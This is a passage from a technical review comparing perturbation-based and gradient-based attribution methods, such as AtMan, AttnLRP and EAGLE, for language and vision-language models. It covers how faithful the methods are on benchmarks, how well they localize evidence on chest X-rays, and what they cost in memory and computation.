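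Comparing the old and new texts doesn't solve the problem. In an example from Bousselham and colleagues, a model shown a coucal, a kind of bird, with part of the image hidden writes "a bird". A measure based on matching words penalises this answer heavily, while one based on meaning may give too much credit to a vague answer.

Their solution is to keep the text fixed and measure how likely it remains. For a text of T tokens, perplexity is

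PPL = exp( −(1/T) Σₜ log P(yₜ | image, earlier tokens) )

and the normalized perplexity is the perplexity with *p* percent of the pixels removed, divided by the perplexity for the full image. Consider the earlier answer with token probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2. Its perplexity is 3.16. If hiding part of the image lowers the second probability to 0.05, the perplexity rises to 6.32, so the normalized value is 2. This is the exponential of the average increase in loss per token, the same increase that AtMan measures.

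Bousselham and colleagues replace up to 90% of the pixels with the dataset's average colour and compute the area under the curve, which is 0.9 if nothing changes. A larger area is better when they replace the highest-scoring pixels first, and the reverse is true when they start with the lowest-scoring pixels.

For LLaVA-1.5 on the image questions of VQA 2.0, all eight methods scored close to this baseline of 0.9, between 0.88 and 0.93, when the highest-scoring pixels were removed first. Removing those pixels barely changed the model's average confidence, so the test could hardly separate the methods. Perhaps the model could guess many of the answers from the question. The test also uses the correct answer as its target even when the model would have answered differently. And because the measure is exponential, a few images can dominate an average. For example, nine values of 1 and one of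 100 average 10.9.

Holding the text fixed answers the objection that words disappear. Yuan and colleagues do the same with whole reasoning traces and limit the computation by changing tokens in at most 20 groups. As with AtMan, though, clues in the fixed text can make later words look less dependent on the image than they are.

Li and colleagues use localization instead. A map scores well if it highlights the right object for a noun and very little for a function word. They don't count prepositions and numbers as function words, because these can depend on where objects are and how many there are. They do count pronouns, but a model may well produce "she" based on the person in the picture, and a faithful map would then lose points.

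### The effect of the replacement

In the earlier comparison of 11 methods on a vision transformer, Integrated Gradients came first or last depending on whether the test hid pixels with blur or with black. Bousselham and colleagues similarly found that, with BakLLaVA, it came second of eight methods when the test replaced the highest-scoring pixels with average-coloured ones, and last when the test started from a blurred image and revealed the highest-scoring pixels.

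Another deletion test in their appendix seems to remove the same pixels and fill them with the same colour, yet Integrated Gradients came fifth. The published description doesn't explain the difference. The two sets of scores are on very different scales, so the team may have normalized the perplexities differently.

Where in the model the replacement happens also matters. Yuan and colleagues blur the pixels and rerun the image encoder at every step, which keeps the encoder from passing the original details to neighbouring tokens. For text they use padding tokens, so a ranking that mixes words and image patches depends partly on whether blur or padding does more damage.

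### Circular tests

A method that finds important tokens by deleting them has an advantage in a test that deletes tokens. Leave-one-out ranks first the token whose removal hurts the answer most, so if the test removes tokens one at a time in the same way, no other method can produce a larger first drop. EAGLE has a larger advantage because its search maximizes sufficiency and necessity, the quantities that insertion and deletion curves plot. Good scores on these curves are therefore weaker evidence for EAGLE than for a method that doesn't optimize for them.

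The advantage doesn't guarantee a good score. Yuan and colleagues compared eight methods on Qwen3-VL-8B by the areas under their deletion and insertion curves, and ReAGent, which replaces random groups of tokens, was among the two weakest in every comparison.

There are also good reasons to treat leave-one-out as the reference. It measures what the model does when a token is missing, which is often what a user wants to know, and it requires no theory of how influence travels through the network. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adds that leave-one-out depends only on the function a model computes, unlike AttnLRP's product rule. For the product of 2, 3 and 4, that rule gives relevances of 6, 6 and 12 or of 12, 6 and 6, depending on which two numbers the model multiplies first. Leave-one-out gives each number 24 in both cases, because setting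 any of them to zero makes the product zero.

Those three scores add up to 72, so leave-one-out doesn't divide the output into shares. As described earlier, the result also depends on how one removes the token, and redundant evidence gets little or no credit.

### How well LRP agrees with leave-one-out

To find out whether the order of multiplication matters in practice, You and colleagues trained two small softmax-free attention networks on images of handwritten digits. The networks had the same weights and computed the same function, but one calculated (QKᵀ)V and the other Q(KᵀV). AttnLRP's attributions for the two had a correlation of only 0.79, and their correlations with leave-one-out were 0.07 and −0.07. Integrated Gradients gave identical results for both networks, but its correlation with leave-one-out was −0.37, so a method can be consistent without agreeing with leave-one-out. In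 an ordinary transformer, the softmax between the two products fixes the order of calculation, so this inconsistency can't arise.

Their other experiment used BERT, trained to classify the sentiment of sentences (SST) and full film reviews (IMDB). They masked each token in turn, recorded the change in the predicted logit, and correlated these changes with each method's attributions. They also ran deletion tests. The deletion score in the table, where higher is better, is the model's average output when the least relevant tokens are deleted first, minus its average output when the most relevant are deleted first.

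| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | Deletion score, SST | Correlation with leave-one-out, IMDB | Deletion score, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0.78 | 1 | 3.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

CP-LRP is an older variant that treats attention weights as constants and sends all relevance through the value vectors, so it doesn't need a rule for the softmax. It had a higher correlation than AttnLRP on SST, which You and colleagues attribute to AttnLRP's rules for the softmax and for products. When they switched from AttnLRP to CP-LRP in one layer at a time, the gains were largest in certain middle and late layers.

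They give two reasons why the softmax rule might fail. The first is that a softmax produces equal positive weights when all its inputs are equal, so relevance may spread to tokens that contribute nothing. This doesn't fit AttnLRP's rule very well, because the rule multiplies by the attention score and so passes no relevance to a score of zero. The second, more convincing reason is that the rule relies on the slope of the softmax, which can miss the effect of removing a token altogether, as it did in the earlier examples of surplus evidence.

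The experiment doesn't isolate the softmax, though. Switching to CP-LRP also stops AttnLRP from giving half of the relevance to the attention weights, so either change could explain the improvement. On IMDB, there was almost no improvement.

The deletion scores raise a larger doubt about using leave-one-out as the standard. Leave-one-out did slightly worse than both LRP variants on SST and only about half as well on IMDB, even though the test itself removes tokens. The likely reason is redundancy. If a long review calls a film dull in five different ways, removing any one word changes the prediction very little, so the leave-one-out ranking is mostly noise. A low correlation with leave-one-out therefore isn't necessarily a fault in the other method, at least for long texts.

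### Editing the evidence out of chest X-rays

Localization would be a better test of faithfulness if one knew that the model had used the marked region. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, try to establish this with an image editor called RadEdit, which can redraw part of an X-ray realistically. They start with three datasets in which experts drew boxes around findings, and ask a model whether there is evidence of each finding. A question has to pass three checks:

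1. The model answers it correctly.
2. The answer changes when RadEdit redraws the marked region without the finding.
3. The answer stays the same when RadEdit redraws the rest of the image instead.

In every combination of model, dataset and answer format, at most about a third of the correct answers passed all three checks. On the ImaGenome dataset, Gemma3-4B answered 85% of the questions correctly but passed the checks on only 3% of the total. MedGemma-4B, which has medical training, answered 58% correctly and passed on 20%.

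This doesn't mean that the models found the right answers in the wrong places. Every question concerns a finding that is present, so a model that always says "yes" would pass the first check every time and never pass the second. The filter can also exclude findings that depend on the whole picture, such as an enlarged heart, which doctors judge by comparing its width with that of the chest.

The questions that passed form a benchmark with 1,880 direct answers and 2,060 answers with step-by-step reasoning, from six models. Xiong and colleagues tested 11 existing methods and their own, MedFocus. The table gives the overlap with the experts' boxes for some of them, as a percentage, for direct answers:

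| Method | ImaGenome | VinDR-CXR | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 2.7 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 11.7 | 9.4 | 13.1 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.2 | 7.7 | 22.7 |
| Occlusion | 22.2 | 13.6 | 20.6 |
| MedFocus | 54.3 | 14.9 | 33.0 |

Gradient-weighted attention had the best overlap of the existing methods on two datasets. But its recall was almost exactly 100% and its precision was no higher than its overlap, so its boxes must have covered nearly the whole image. Highlighting nearly everything therefore gave better overlap on those datasets than any existing method that was more selective. Xiong and colleagues conclude that none of the 11 methods reliably identifies the evidence behind the models' answers.

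Part of the failure comes from how the maps are converted into boxes. The standard procedure kept only the top 10% of non-zero scores. When the researchers used separate questions to choose the cut-off for each method and model, average overlap rose from 13.2% to 26.4% for Integrated Gradients and from 20.4% to 25.8% for occlusion. This reversed the ranking of the two methods, although their maps had not changed. Both still scored well below MedFocus, which reached 37.9%.

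MedFocus is itself a perturbation method. It blacks out named parts of the anatomy, such as the left lung or the heart, and selects the part whose removal makes the model's original answer least likely. It probably benefits more from its choice of regions than from its resemblance to the editing that produced the benchmark. When Xiong and colleagues made it more like the filter by using RadEdit instead of black boxes, the overlap fell from 37.9% to 32.3%. MedFocus takes its list of body parts from ImaGenome, where its lead is largest. On VinDR-CXR it barely beat occlusion, which had higher precision.

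The filter shows that the marked region was necessary for an answer under this kind of editing, but the model may also have used evidence outside it. An attribution that correctly highlights that evidence loses points.

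## Which kind of method gives more accurate attributions?

Whether perturbation or gradient-based methods are more accurate depends on the task, and two methods of the same kind often differ more in accuracy than the two kinds do. AtMan does well when the answer to a question appears in one place in a document, but badly when the evidence is spread over a long text. How it compares with other methods on current vision-language models is less clear, because the three recent comparisons described below don't include it.

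### AtMan's results in 2023

Deiseroth and colleagues compared AtMan with gradient-based methods on the two localization tests described earlier. They ran the SQuAD test on GPT-J, a text generator with 6 billion parameters, and the OpenImages test on a version of MAGMA of the same size. One of the gradient-based methods was an earlier version of Chefer and colleagues' gradient-weighted attention that also used LRP.

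| Method | SQuAD precision | OpenImages precision | OpenImages precision, middle half | OpenImages recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input × Gradient | 51.7 | 59.1 | 59.0 | 10.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 49.5 | 60.5 | 60.6 | 10.7 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 72.7 | 58.3 | 57.8 | 11.7 |
| AtMan | 73.7 | 65.5 | 70.2 | 15.7 |

On SQuAD, AtMan and gradient-weighted attention were about equally good, with AtMan only one point higher in precision and slightly lower in recall. AtMan's lead on OpenImages was larger, but even a uniform map, with the same score everywhere, would have a precision of about 56 there. Gradient-weighted attention barely exceeded that, and GradCAM, another gradient-based method, fell just below it at 55.2. Both gradient-based methods therefore did poorly on MAGMA, and AtMan was only about ten points better than the uniform map.

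The "middle half" column leaves out the quarter of images with the highest precision and the quarter with the lowest. This raises AtMan's average by nearly five points and barely changes the others, so AtMan must have done much worse on a minority of images than on the rest.

Only AtMan was tuned, and only on OpenImages, which may explain part of its five-point lead there. However, the table gives the competitors' scores for whole image tokens, which favours them. At the level of single pixels, Integrated Gradients had a precision of only 46.1 and Input × Gradient 38.0, and both had a recall below 1.

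AtMan was also more accurate on BLIP's image encoder, with a precision of 64.6 and a recall of 26.4, compared with 59.7 and 20.2 for gradient-weighted attention. Gradient-weighted attention did better there than on MAGMA, especially in recall. This is consistent with the suspicion that MAGMA's adapters or its token-by-token generation cause some of the errors in that method's maps.

The largest gap was on GQA, whose questions often involve several objects and their relations. AtMan had a precision of 52.4 and Integrated Gradients 33.3, though Integrated Gradients had better recall (27.0 against 24.3). Deiseroth and colleagues call these results preliminary. They picked 10,000 questions at random. The 6-billion-parameter MAGMA answers fewer than half of GQA's questions correctly, so many of the marked regions may have played no part in its answers.

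Larger versions of MAGMA gave slightly worse maps. AtMan's precision on OpenImages was 64.8 with 13 billion parameters and 63.6 with 30 billion, although the largest model was better than the smallest on two of three sets of questions. The team suggests that more complex models have more complex explanations, which don't necessarily match what people marked any better.

### AtMan in the AttnLRP comparison

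In 2024, Achtibat and colleagues included AtMan in a broader test of their own method, AttnLRP. They tuned AtMan for each model and dataset, trying suppression factors from 0.1 to 1. The best values were 0.7 for Mixtral and for Llama 2 on IMDB film reviews, 0.9 for Flan-T5, and 1 for the vision transformers and for Llama 2 on Wikipedia. They grouped similar tokens only in the vision transformers, where the best similarity threshold was 0.1, below the 0.7 that Deiseroth and colleagues used.

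The first three columns of the table give deletion scores of the kind that You and colleagues used, where higher means more faithful. The last two columns measure localization on SQuAD v2 questions that the model answered correctly. Each entry in these columns gives the share of questions for which the highest-scoring token was in the marked answer, followed in brackets by the overlap with the answer.

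| Method | Vision transformer, ImageNet | Llama 2, IMDB | Llama 2, Wikipedia | Mixtral, SQuAD v2 | Flan-T5, SQuAD v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.07 | 0.03 (0.09) | 0.03 (0.08) |
| Input × Gradient | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 (0.35) | 0.60 (0.39) |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 (0.44) | 0.10 (0.16) |
| GradCAM | 0.27 | −0.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 (0.72) | 0.81 (0.70) |
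| Gradient-weighted attention | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 (0.40) | 0.94 (0.53) |
| AtMan | 0.70 | −0.20 | 3.31 | 0.86 (0.83) | 0.88 (0.80) |
| KernelSHAP | 4.71 | – | – | – | – |
| CP-LRP | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 (0.40) | 0.91 (0.83) |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 (0.72) | 0.94 (0.84) |

AttnLRP scores best in every column except overlap on Mixtral, where AtMan scores 0.83 and AttnLRP 0.72. AtMan's maps for questions are usually sparse, so few words outside the answer get a positive score. Gradient-weighted attention puts its highest score on the answer more often than AtMan does, but it also highlights much of the surrounding text, which lowers its overlap to 0.40.

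AtMan did no better than random scores on film reviews. Its result there is reported as −0.20, but as −0.05 in an appendix, and the conclusion holds for either number. On Wikipedia, where Llama 2 had to predict the next word, AtMan scored well above random but only about a third as high as AttnLRP or gradient-weighted attention.

Even on SQuAD v2, AtMan sometimes failed badly. When Mixtral answered "France" to a question about where Normandy is, AttnLRP gave the word "France" in the text the highest score, while AtMan missed it. In another example, Flan-T5 was asked how much dust the wind blows out of the Sahara. AtMan highlighted the correct number but gave a word in the question about the same score. This may not be an error, since the wording of a question can determine whether the answer is a number.

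### Why AtMan ranks so differently in the two studies

The two studies' findings are more consistent than their headline results suggest. AtMan does well at finding an answer in a paragraph in both studies, and the 2023 study couldn't include AttnLRP, which later beat AtMan overall, because it didn't exist yet. The main difference is that Achtibat and colleagues added tasks that don't suit AtMan and measured faithfulness instead of localization.

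The version of AtMan in this test suppresses one text token at a time, so the rest of a film review can make up for the suppressed token. Leave-one-out probably did badly on film reviews in tests by You and colleagues for the same reason. In SQuAD, by contrast, the answer is a short phrase that may appear only once.

AtMan has another weakness when the task is to predict the next word of an article. The last few words often matter most because of grammar alone, and AtMan probably underestimates the importance of the very last one, as explained earlier. This hardly affects questions about a document, where the evidence comes much earlier in the prompt.

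AtMan also explains a different quantity from the one the faithfulness test measures. AtMan records changes in the loss, which depends on how the target's logit compares with all the others, but the test records only the target's logit. Suppose the logits for a positive and a negative review are 4 and 1, and suppressing a word lowers them to 3 and 0. The probabilities stay the same, so AtMan gives the word a score of zero, yet the test counts a drop of 1. Achtibat and colleagues computed the other methods' attributions from the logit, so those methods explained the quantity the test measured.

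The team adjusted AtMan's settings for each task, so poor tuning can't explain its low scores. The tuned values also support the earlier point that no single suppression factor suits every model.

The results on vision transformers are harder to explain. AtMan scored 0.70 on the model in the table and 1.58 on a larger one. On another large model, which uses bigger patches, it scored 0.09 and AttnLRP scored 6.06. The first-layer embeddings of a plain vision transformer come straight from the pixels, so AtMan may have grouped patches by colour alone. With a threshold of 0.1, the groups may also have covered much of the image. But AtMan located objects reasonably well in BLIP, whose encoder also starts from raw patches.

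### Perturbing the input can work better than perturbing attention

Perturbation methods can score well on vision transformers, although AtMan did not. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by hiding random sets of image regions, scored 4.71 on the model in the table and 4.35 and 4.90 on the two larger ones. On the first model, it beat every method outside the LRP family by a wide margin, and it also beat the original form of CP-LRP. Achtibat and colleagues ran KernelSHAP with 2,000 samples per image and 100 regions. AtMan could score 196 tokens separately, so low resolution can't be the main reason for its poor result.

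KernelSHAP hides many regions at once, which helps it detect redundant evidence. AtMan groups tokens with similar embeddings for the same purpose, but this relies on those tokens belonging to the same object. The team did not run KernelSHAP on the language models because it needs too many samples.

LRP has its own weak point, because it needs a suitable rule for every component of the model. Mixtral is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a small routing network chooses a few feed-forward networks for each token. CP-LRP has no special rule for the routing or for some of the products inside the feed-forward networks. The researchers added AttnLRP's rules to it one group at a time and measured how often the highest-scoring token was in the answer:

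| Rules used on Mixtral | Highest score in the answer | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP throughout | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| AttnLRP's rules for attention | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Also for products in the feed-forward networks | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| Also for routing | 0.96 | 0.72 |

AtMan only runs the model forward, so it reached 0.86 without any rules for these components. It would have been the better choice for Mixtral until someone had worked out the right rules. On Flan-T5, which has neither of these components, CP-LRP already scored 0.91. New architectures can also cause problems for AtMan, but only where they change how information moves between tokens, as the linear attention layers in Qwen3.5 do.

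The best rules for images also took some tuning. The modified rule for linear layers, which gives more weight to contributions with the same sign as the output, raised CP-LRP's score on the vision transformer from 2.53 to 6.06, close to AttnLRP's 6.19. Most of AttnLRP's lead over other methods on images therefore comes from that rule rather than from its treatment of attention.

### EAGLE and gradient-based methods on image captions

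EAGLE is the clearest example of a perturbation method outperforming gradient-based methods on current vision-language models. Chen and colleagues compared it with LLaVA-CAM, which weights a model's activations by their gradients, and IGOS++, which uses gradients to find a mask over the image. The table shows the results for captions by the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. It includes two reduced versions of EAGLE, each of which searches for regions using only one of EAGLE's two scores.

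| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CAM | 0.561 | 0.546 |
| IGOS++ | 0.560 | 0.507 |
| EAGLE, sufficiency only | 0.698 | 0.525 |
| EAGLE, necessity only | 0.618 | 0.461 |
| EAGLE | 0.701 | 0.460 |

EAGLE's search maximizes almost the same quantities that insertion and deletion measure, so its reduced versions give a fairer comparison. The version that uses only necessity doesn't optimize for insertion, yet it still beats both gradient-based methods on that test by about 0.06, less than half of the full method's lead of 0.14. The version that uses only sufficiency doesn't optimize for deletion, and it does worse than IGOS++ on that test, so EAGLE's lead on deletion disappears.

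The competition was also weak. A random ranking should get about the same score for insertion and deletion on average, because a random order is still random when reversed. LLaVA-CAM's two scores differ by only 0.014 in the table. With LLaVA-1.5, its insertion score was slightly lower than its deletion score (0.530 and 0.532), so its maps for whole captions contained almost no information about which regions mattered to that model.

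Localization provides more independent evidence, because EAGLE's search doesn't use human annotations. For words that name objects, Chen and colleagues checked whether the highest point of the map fell inside the object. With the same Qwen model, it did for 74% of objects with EAGLE, 60% with IGOS++ and 14% with LLaVA-CAM. Li and colleagues' Token Activation Map, which uses the model's activations and needs no gradients, reached 41%. With LLaVA-1.5, Token Activation Map fell to 14% while EAGLE reached 78%, so EAGLE's accuracy seems to depend less on the model. This test measures only where the map's highest point falls.

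The differences were much smaller when the models answered questions. On MMVP, a set of questions about visual details, EAGLE scored 0.782 on insertion and LLaVA-CAM 0.751, both with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. The models can produce much of the text in these answers without the image, so there is less for any method to attribute to the image.

Chen and colleagues also tried to correct false answers about objects by removing the regions that each method identified as responsible. Across three models, removing at most 10% of the regions corrected about twice as many answers with EAGLE as with the best competing method. This test is also partly circular, because EAGLE finds its regions by removing them and checking the result, but it does show that the method can be useful.

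### DEX-AR's results

A different perturbation method, RISE, did badly in a test by Bousselham and colleagues, who compared their gradient-based method, DEX-AR, with up to eight others. RISE covers random parts of the image many times and scores each pixel by how likely the answer was when that pixel was visible. The table shows how much less certain the models became of the correct ImageNet label as the test removed the highest-scoring pixels. Higher is better, and 0.9 means no change.

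| Method | LLaVA-1.5 | BakLLaVA | PaliGemma | Florence-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 2.17 | 11.47 | 1.71 | 0.78 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.63 | 13.50 | 1.86 | 0.84 |
| RISE | 1.24 | 6.39 | 1.63 | 0.83 |
| DEX-AR | 2.31 | 18.10 | 2.71 | 0.85 |

DEX-AR came first on all four models, while RISE came last on two of them and second to last on BakLLaVA. Raw attention came second on LLaVA-1.5, despite the reasons to distrust it. On Florence-2, every method scored below 0.9, and removing the supposedly important pixels made the correct label more likely on average, so those results mean little.

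Integrated Gradients came second on BakLLaVA with 13.50, but removing its lowest-scoring pixels first gave 12.77, so its ranking of pixels made little difference to the score. This is probably because its maps are noisy, so both orders remove pixels scattered over the whole image, which does a lot of damage. For DEX-AR, the two figures were 18.10 and 2.48.

On questions from VQA 2.0, DEX-AR's advantage nearly disappeared. On BakLLaVA, it scored 1.13, just ahead of the next best method at 1.09. On PaliGemma, it scored 0.95, slightly behind gradient-weighted attention at 0.96.

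In a localization test on Pascal VOC photographs, DEX-AR had the best overlap with marked objects on all four models. Its lead was 7.4 percentage points on LLaVA-1.5 but only 0.2 on PaliGemma. GradCAM had higher precision on PaliGemma, scoring 27.0 to DEX-AR's 20.4, although Bousselham and colleagues write that DEX-AR keeps its lead on that model. They tested no perturbation method on this dataset.

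EAGLE and RISE both hide parts of the image, so perturbation alone can't explain their opposite results. EAGLE selects each region based on those already chosen, whereas RISE averages over random masks, and a random mask rarely hides all the evidence at once. The two methods were also compared with different competitors, using different measures. In Xiong and colleagues' tests on chest X-rays, the scores didn't divide by kind of method either, as occlusion scored much closer to Integrated Gradients than to MedFocus, the other perturbation method.

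### Attribution for long answers

In September 2026, Yuan and colleagues compared methods on answers with written reasoning, using six sets of visual questions that include mathematics, puzzles and college exams. Their method, VTRACE, described earlier, adds up all routes through the generated text and needs no backward pass. The table gives averages over the six sets for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, first for image tokens alone and then for image and text tokens ranked together.

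| Method | Image: insertion | Image: deletion | Image and text: insertion | Image and text: deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAGent | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| HETA | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| Attention rollout | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| AttnLRP | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| VTRACE | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.18 |

AttnLRP beat ReAGent, the only pure perturbation method in the comparison, on all six sets. ReAGent's scores may be no better than chance. The test keeps insertion curves from falling and deletion curves from rising, so even a random ranking would score somewhat higher for insertion than for deletion. But ReAGent relies on plausible replacement words, which have no natural equivalent for image patches, so its result is weak evidence of how AtMan or EAGLE would have done.

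Attention rollout matched AttnLRP on insertion for images, even though it doesn't use the output. The target here is an entire response, often with many reasoning steps, so knowing broadly where information flows may be nearly as useful as explaining particular words. AttnLRP was better on deletion.

VTRACE's lead comes mostly from following evidence indirectly, through the generated text. Without these indirect routes, its insertion score fell to 0.58 for images, level with AttnLRP, and to 0.47 for images and text together, well below AttnLRP. AtMan could in principle supply the same kind of direct attributions, because each perturbed run gives the change in loss at every later position.

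Ranking words and image patches together is difficult because methods often give text higher scores. When Qwen3-VL correctly counted two dogs in a picture, two of VTRACE's competitors had no image patch among their ten highest-scoring tokens. Yuan and colleagues correct for this with a small perturbation test. They hide the image, the text and then both, and measure how far the log-probability of the response falls each time. If the falls are 3, 5 and 6, the image's Shapley value is

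½ × (3 + 6 − 5) = 2

and the text's is 4. The method then rescales the image scores so that they make up a third of the total. This helped only a little, raising insertion from 0.602 to 0.610 and lowering deletion from 0.200 to 0.187.

AtMan measures both words and patches by the change in loss, so it shouldn't need this correction for differences in scale. But patches are often redundant, so AtMan might also rank the image too low unless it suppresses similar patches together.

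VTRACE kept its lead on a smaller Qwen3-VL and on InternVL3.5. It also led when the model's answer was wrong, though by less on image tokens. The team also used VTRACE in training, giving extra weight to the 40% of response tokens with the highest attributions. Average accuracy on eight benchmarks was 65.3%, compared with 64.0% for the same training with equal weights. They didn't try random weights or weights from other attribution methods, so the gain isn't yet evidence that VTRACE's attributions are more accurate.

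## What do these methods cost in memory and time?

Gradient-based methods need a lot of memory because the backward pass uses results from every layer of the forward pass. Perturbation methods need little more memory than ordinary use of the model, but they run the model many times. Whether memory or time matters more depends on the hardware, the number of input tokens and the length of the answer.

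### Why a backward pass needs stored activations

Activations are the numbers a model computes on the way from input to output. In an ordinary forward pass, the software can discard most of a layer's activations once the next layer has used them. A backward pass uses them again because many slopes depend on them. For example, the slope of a × b with respect to a is b, so the software has to keep b. Attention consists largely of such products. The backward pass starts at the last layer, so the software has to keep the first layer's activations in memory until the pass is nearly finished.

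The memory needed for attention weights adds up quickly. In a model with 32 layers, 32 heads per layer and two bytes per number, an input of 1,000 tokens gives each head a million weights. The weights take 64 MB per layer and 2 GB across all layers. With 5,000 tokens, the total is 51 GB.

A standard backward pass also computes a slope for every parameter, because training needs them. These slopes take up as much memory as the parameters themselves, which is 12 GB for a model with 6 billion parameters. Attribution doesn't use them, so the software can skip computing them.

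### A formula for the cost of perturbation

Perturbing n tokens one at a time takes n + 1 forward passes, including the one for the unchanged input. The passes don't depend on one another, so a GPU can process several in a batch and several machines can share the work:

time ≈ ⌈(n + 1) / (B × G)⌉ × t

Here B is the number of passes in a batch, G is the number of machines that each hold a full copy of the model, t is the time for one batch, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The memory on each machine is roughly

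memory ≈ parameters + B × working memory for one pass

LLaVA-1.5, for instance, represents an image as 24 × 24 = 576 tokens, so a map of the image takes 577 passes, one for each token and one for the unchanged input. If a batch of 16 takes 0.4 seconds, one machine needs 37 batches, or 14.8 seconds. Four machines need ten rounds, or 4 seconds, and the tenth round contains only one pass. If the software saved the answer's probabilities during generation, it can skip the pass for the unchanged input and finish in nine rounds.

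Larger batches help only while the GPU has spare capacity. Once it is fully busy, doubling B also doubles t. Adding machines reduces the waiting time until each has only one pass to run, but it doesn't reduce the total computation.

### AtMan's measurements from 2023

Deiseroth and colleagues compared AtMan with Chefer and colleagues' gradient-weighted attention on one Nvidia A100 GPU with 80 GB of memory. They used prompts of 128 to 1,024 tokens and ran one pass at a time. AtMan needed about as much memory as a plain forward pass, and its memory use grew only slightly with prompt length. The gradient-based method needed more than twice as much and ran out of memory on longer prompts and larger models. AtMan was much slower on long prompts because a prompt of 1,024 tokens required 1,024 perturbed passes.

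They also timed a more realistic task, explaining all 144 image tokens in prompts that averaged 165 tokens. They divided the model's layers among four devices and ran AtMan in batches of 16. AtMan took 1 to 3 seconds of total compute, about ten times as long as the gradient-based method. The formula gives ten batches for this task, so each took roughly 0.1 to 0.3 seconds.

Even with memory improvements, the gradient-based method failed on the largest model, which had 34 billion parameters, when memory was limited to 80 GB. At two bytes each, the parameters take 68 GB, which leaves 12 GB for everything else.

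These 2023 figures describe particular implementations, which the researchers used largely unmodified. The first comparison ran a full backward pass, so some of the extra memory was probably used for parameter gradients. The researchers later computed gradients only for the attention tensors and reached the same conclusion. Input × Gradient, which needs gradients only for the input, still used over 50% more memory than a forward pass.

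The extra memory matters most to companies that serve a model to many users. Deiseroth and colleagues argue that to explain answers with gradients, these companies often have to leave half of a GPU's memory unused during normal operation or run a separate copy of the model for explanations.

### EAGLE's memory and time

EAGLE, the search for important image regions, shows the same trade-off on a newer model. Chen and colleagues measured it against two gradient-based methods on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL:

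| Method | Captions: memory | Captions: time | Questions: memory | Questions: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CAM | 47.2 GB | 22 s | 37.5 GB | 15 s |
| IGOS++ | 96.9 GB | 63 s | 32.8 GB | 31 s |
| EAGLE | 17.7 GB | 436 s | 17.4 GB | 221 s |

For captions, IGOS++ needed more memory than an 80 GB GPU has. EAGLE would fit on a 24 GB consumer card but took about seven minutes per caption.

The greedy search accounts for the time. It takes ½|V|² + ½|V| evaluations to rank |V| regions, or 2,080 for 64 regions. Chen and colleagues count one forward pass per evaluation, but each evaluation scores two versions of the image, so the number of passes may be twice as high.

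Using fewer regions greatly reduces the number of evaluations, which grows with the square of the number of regions. With 36 regions, the search needs 666 evaluations, and in Chen and colleagues' test the insertion score fell only from 0.701 to 0.687. Someone who wants just the ten most important of 64 regions can stop after 595 evaluations.

EAGLE is harder to speed up with more machines than AtMan is, because each step depends on the result of the previous one. Machines can share the work within a step, but ranking 64 regions takes 64 rounds even with unlimited hardware, whereas AtMan could run all its passes at once. Still, five copies of EAGLE fit in the memory that IGOS++ used for captions. On five separate GPUs, they would take at least 87 seconds, which is not much longer than IGOS++ took.

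Token Activation Map avoids the extra memory and time because it uses activations from ordinary forward passes. It took 4.9 seconds and 18.8 GB to explain single words with the same model, though its accuracy varied a lot between models.

### Running fewer and shorter passes

The simplest way to reduce the computation perturbation needs is to suppress several tokens together. Deiseroth and colleagues split a contract of about 500 tokens into about 50 chunks at full stops, commas, line breaks and the word "and", so they needed about 50 perturbed passes instead of 500. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, masked whole sentences when they ran perturbation methods on long documents, which typically made them 20 to 50 times faster. The drawback is that every token in a chunk gets the same score.

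A coarse-to-fine search can recover some of the detail. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, one could test 32 chunks of 32 tokens, then test each token in the two highest-scoring chunks. This takes 1 + 32 + 64 = 97 passes instead of 1,025. However, if two chunks contain the same evidence, both may get low scores, and the search would discard them. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) also uses a guided search to make methods such as Shapley values faster and more effective on long documents.

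Because of the causal mask, positions before token *i* never attend to it, so suppressing it can't affect them. The software can also save time, therefore, by storing the keys and values for those positions once and starting each perturbed pass at token *i*. If the 144 image tokens come first in a prompt of 165 tokens, this cuts the total number of positions to compute by 43%, from 23,760 to 13,464. The saving is larger if a long system prompt comes before the image.

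The saving from reusing computation for earlier tokens is smaller when AtMan suppresses similar tokens together, because each pass has to start at the earliest suppressed token. In models such as ZAYA1-VL-8B, where all image tokens can attend to one another, every pass has to start at the beginning of the image.

When AtMan changes attention only in the language model, as it does with MAGMA, it also runs the image encoder just once. EAGLE changes the image itself, so the encoder has to process every altered version.

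Perturbation can still use a lot of memory if the software keeps unneeded results. With a vocabulary of 262,000 entries, storing a four-byte number for every entry at every position takes 17 GB for a batch of 16 prompts with 1,024 tokens each. AtMan needs only the probabilities of the target tokens. Something like this may explain why leave-one-out, which doesn't need a backward pass, ran out of memory on long sequences in Pan and colleagues' tests.

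### Does score scaling work with fast attention kernels?

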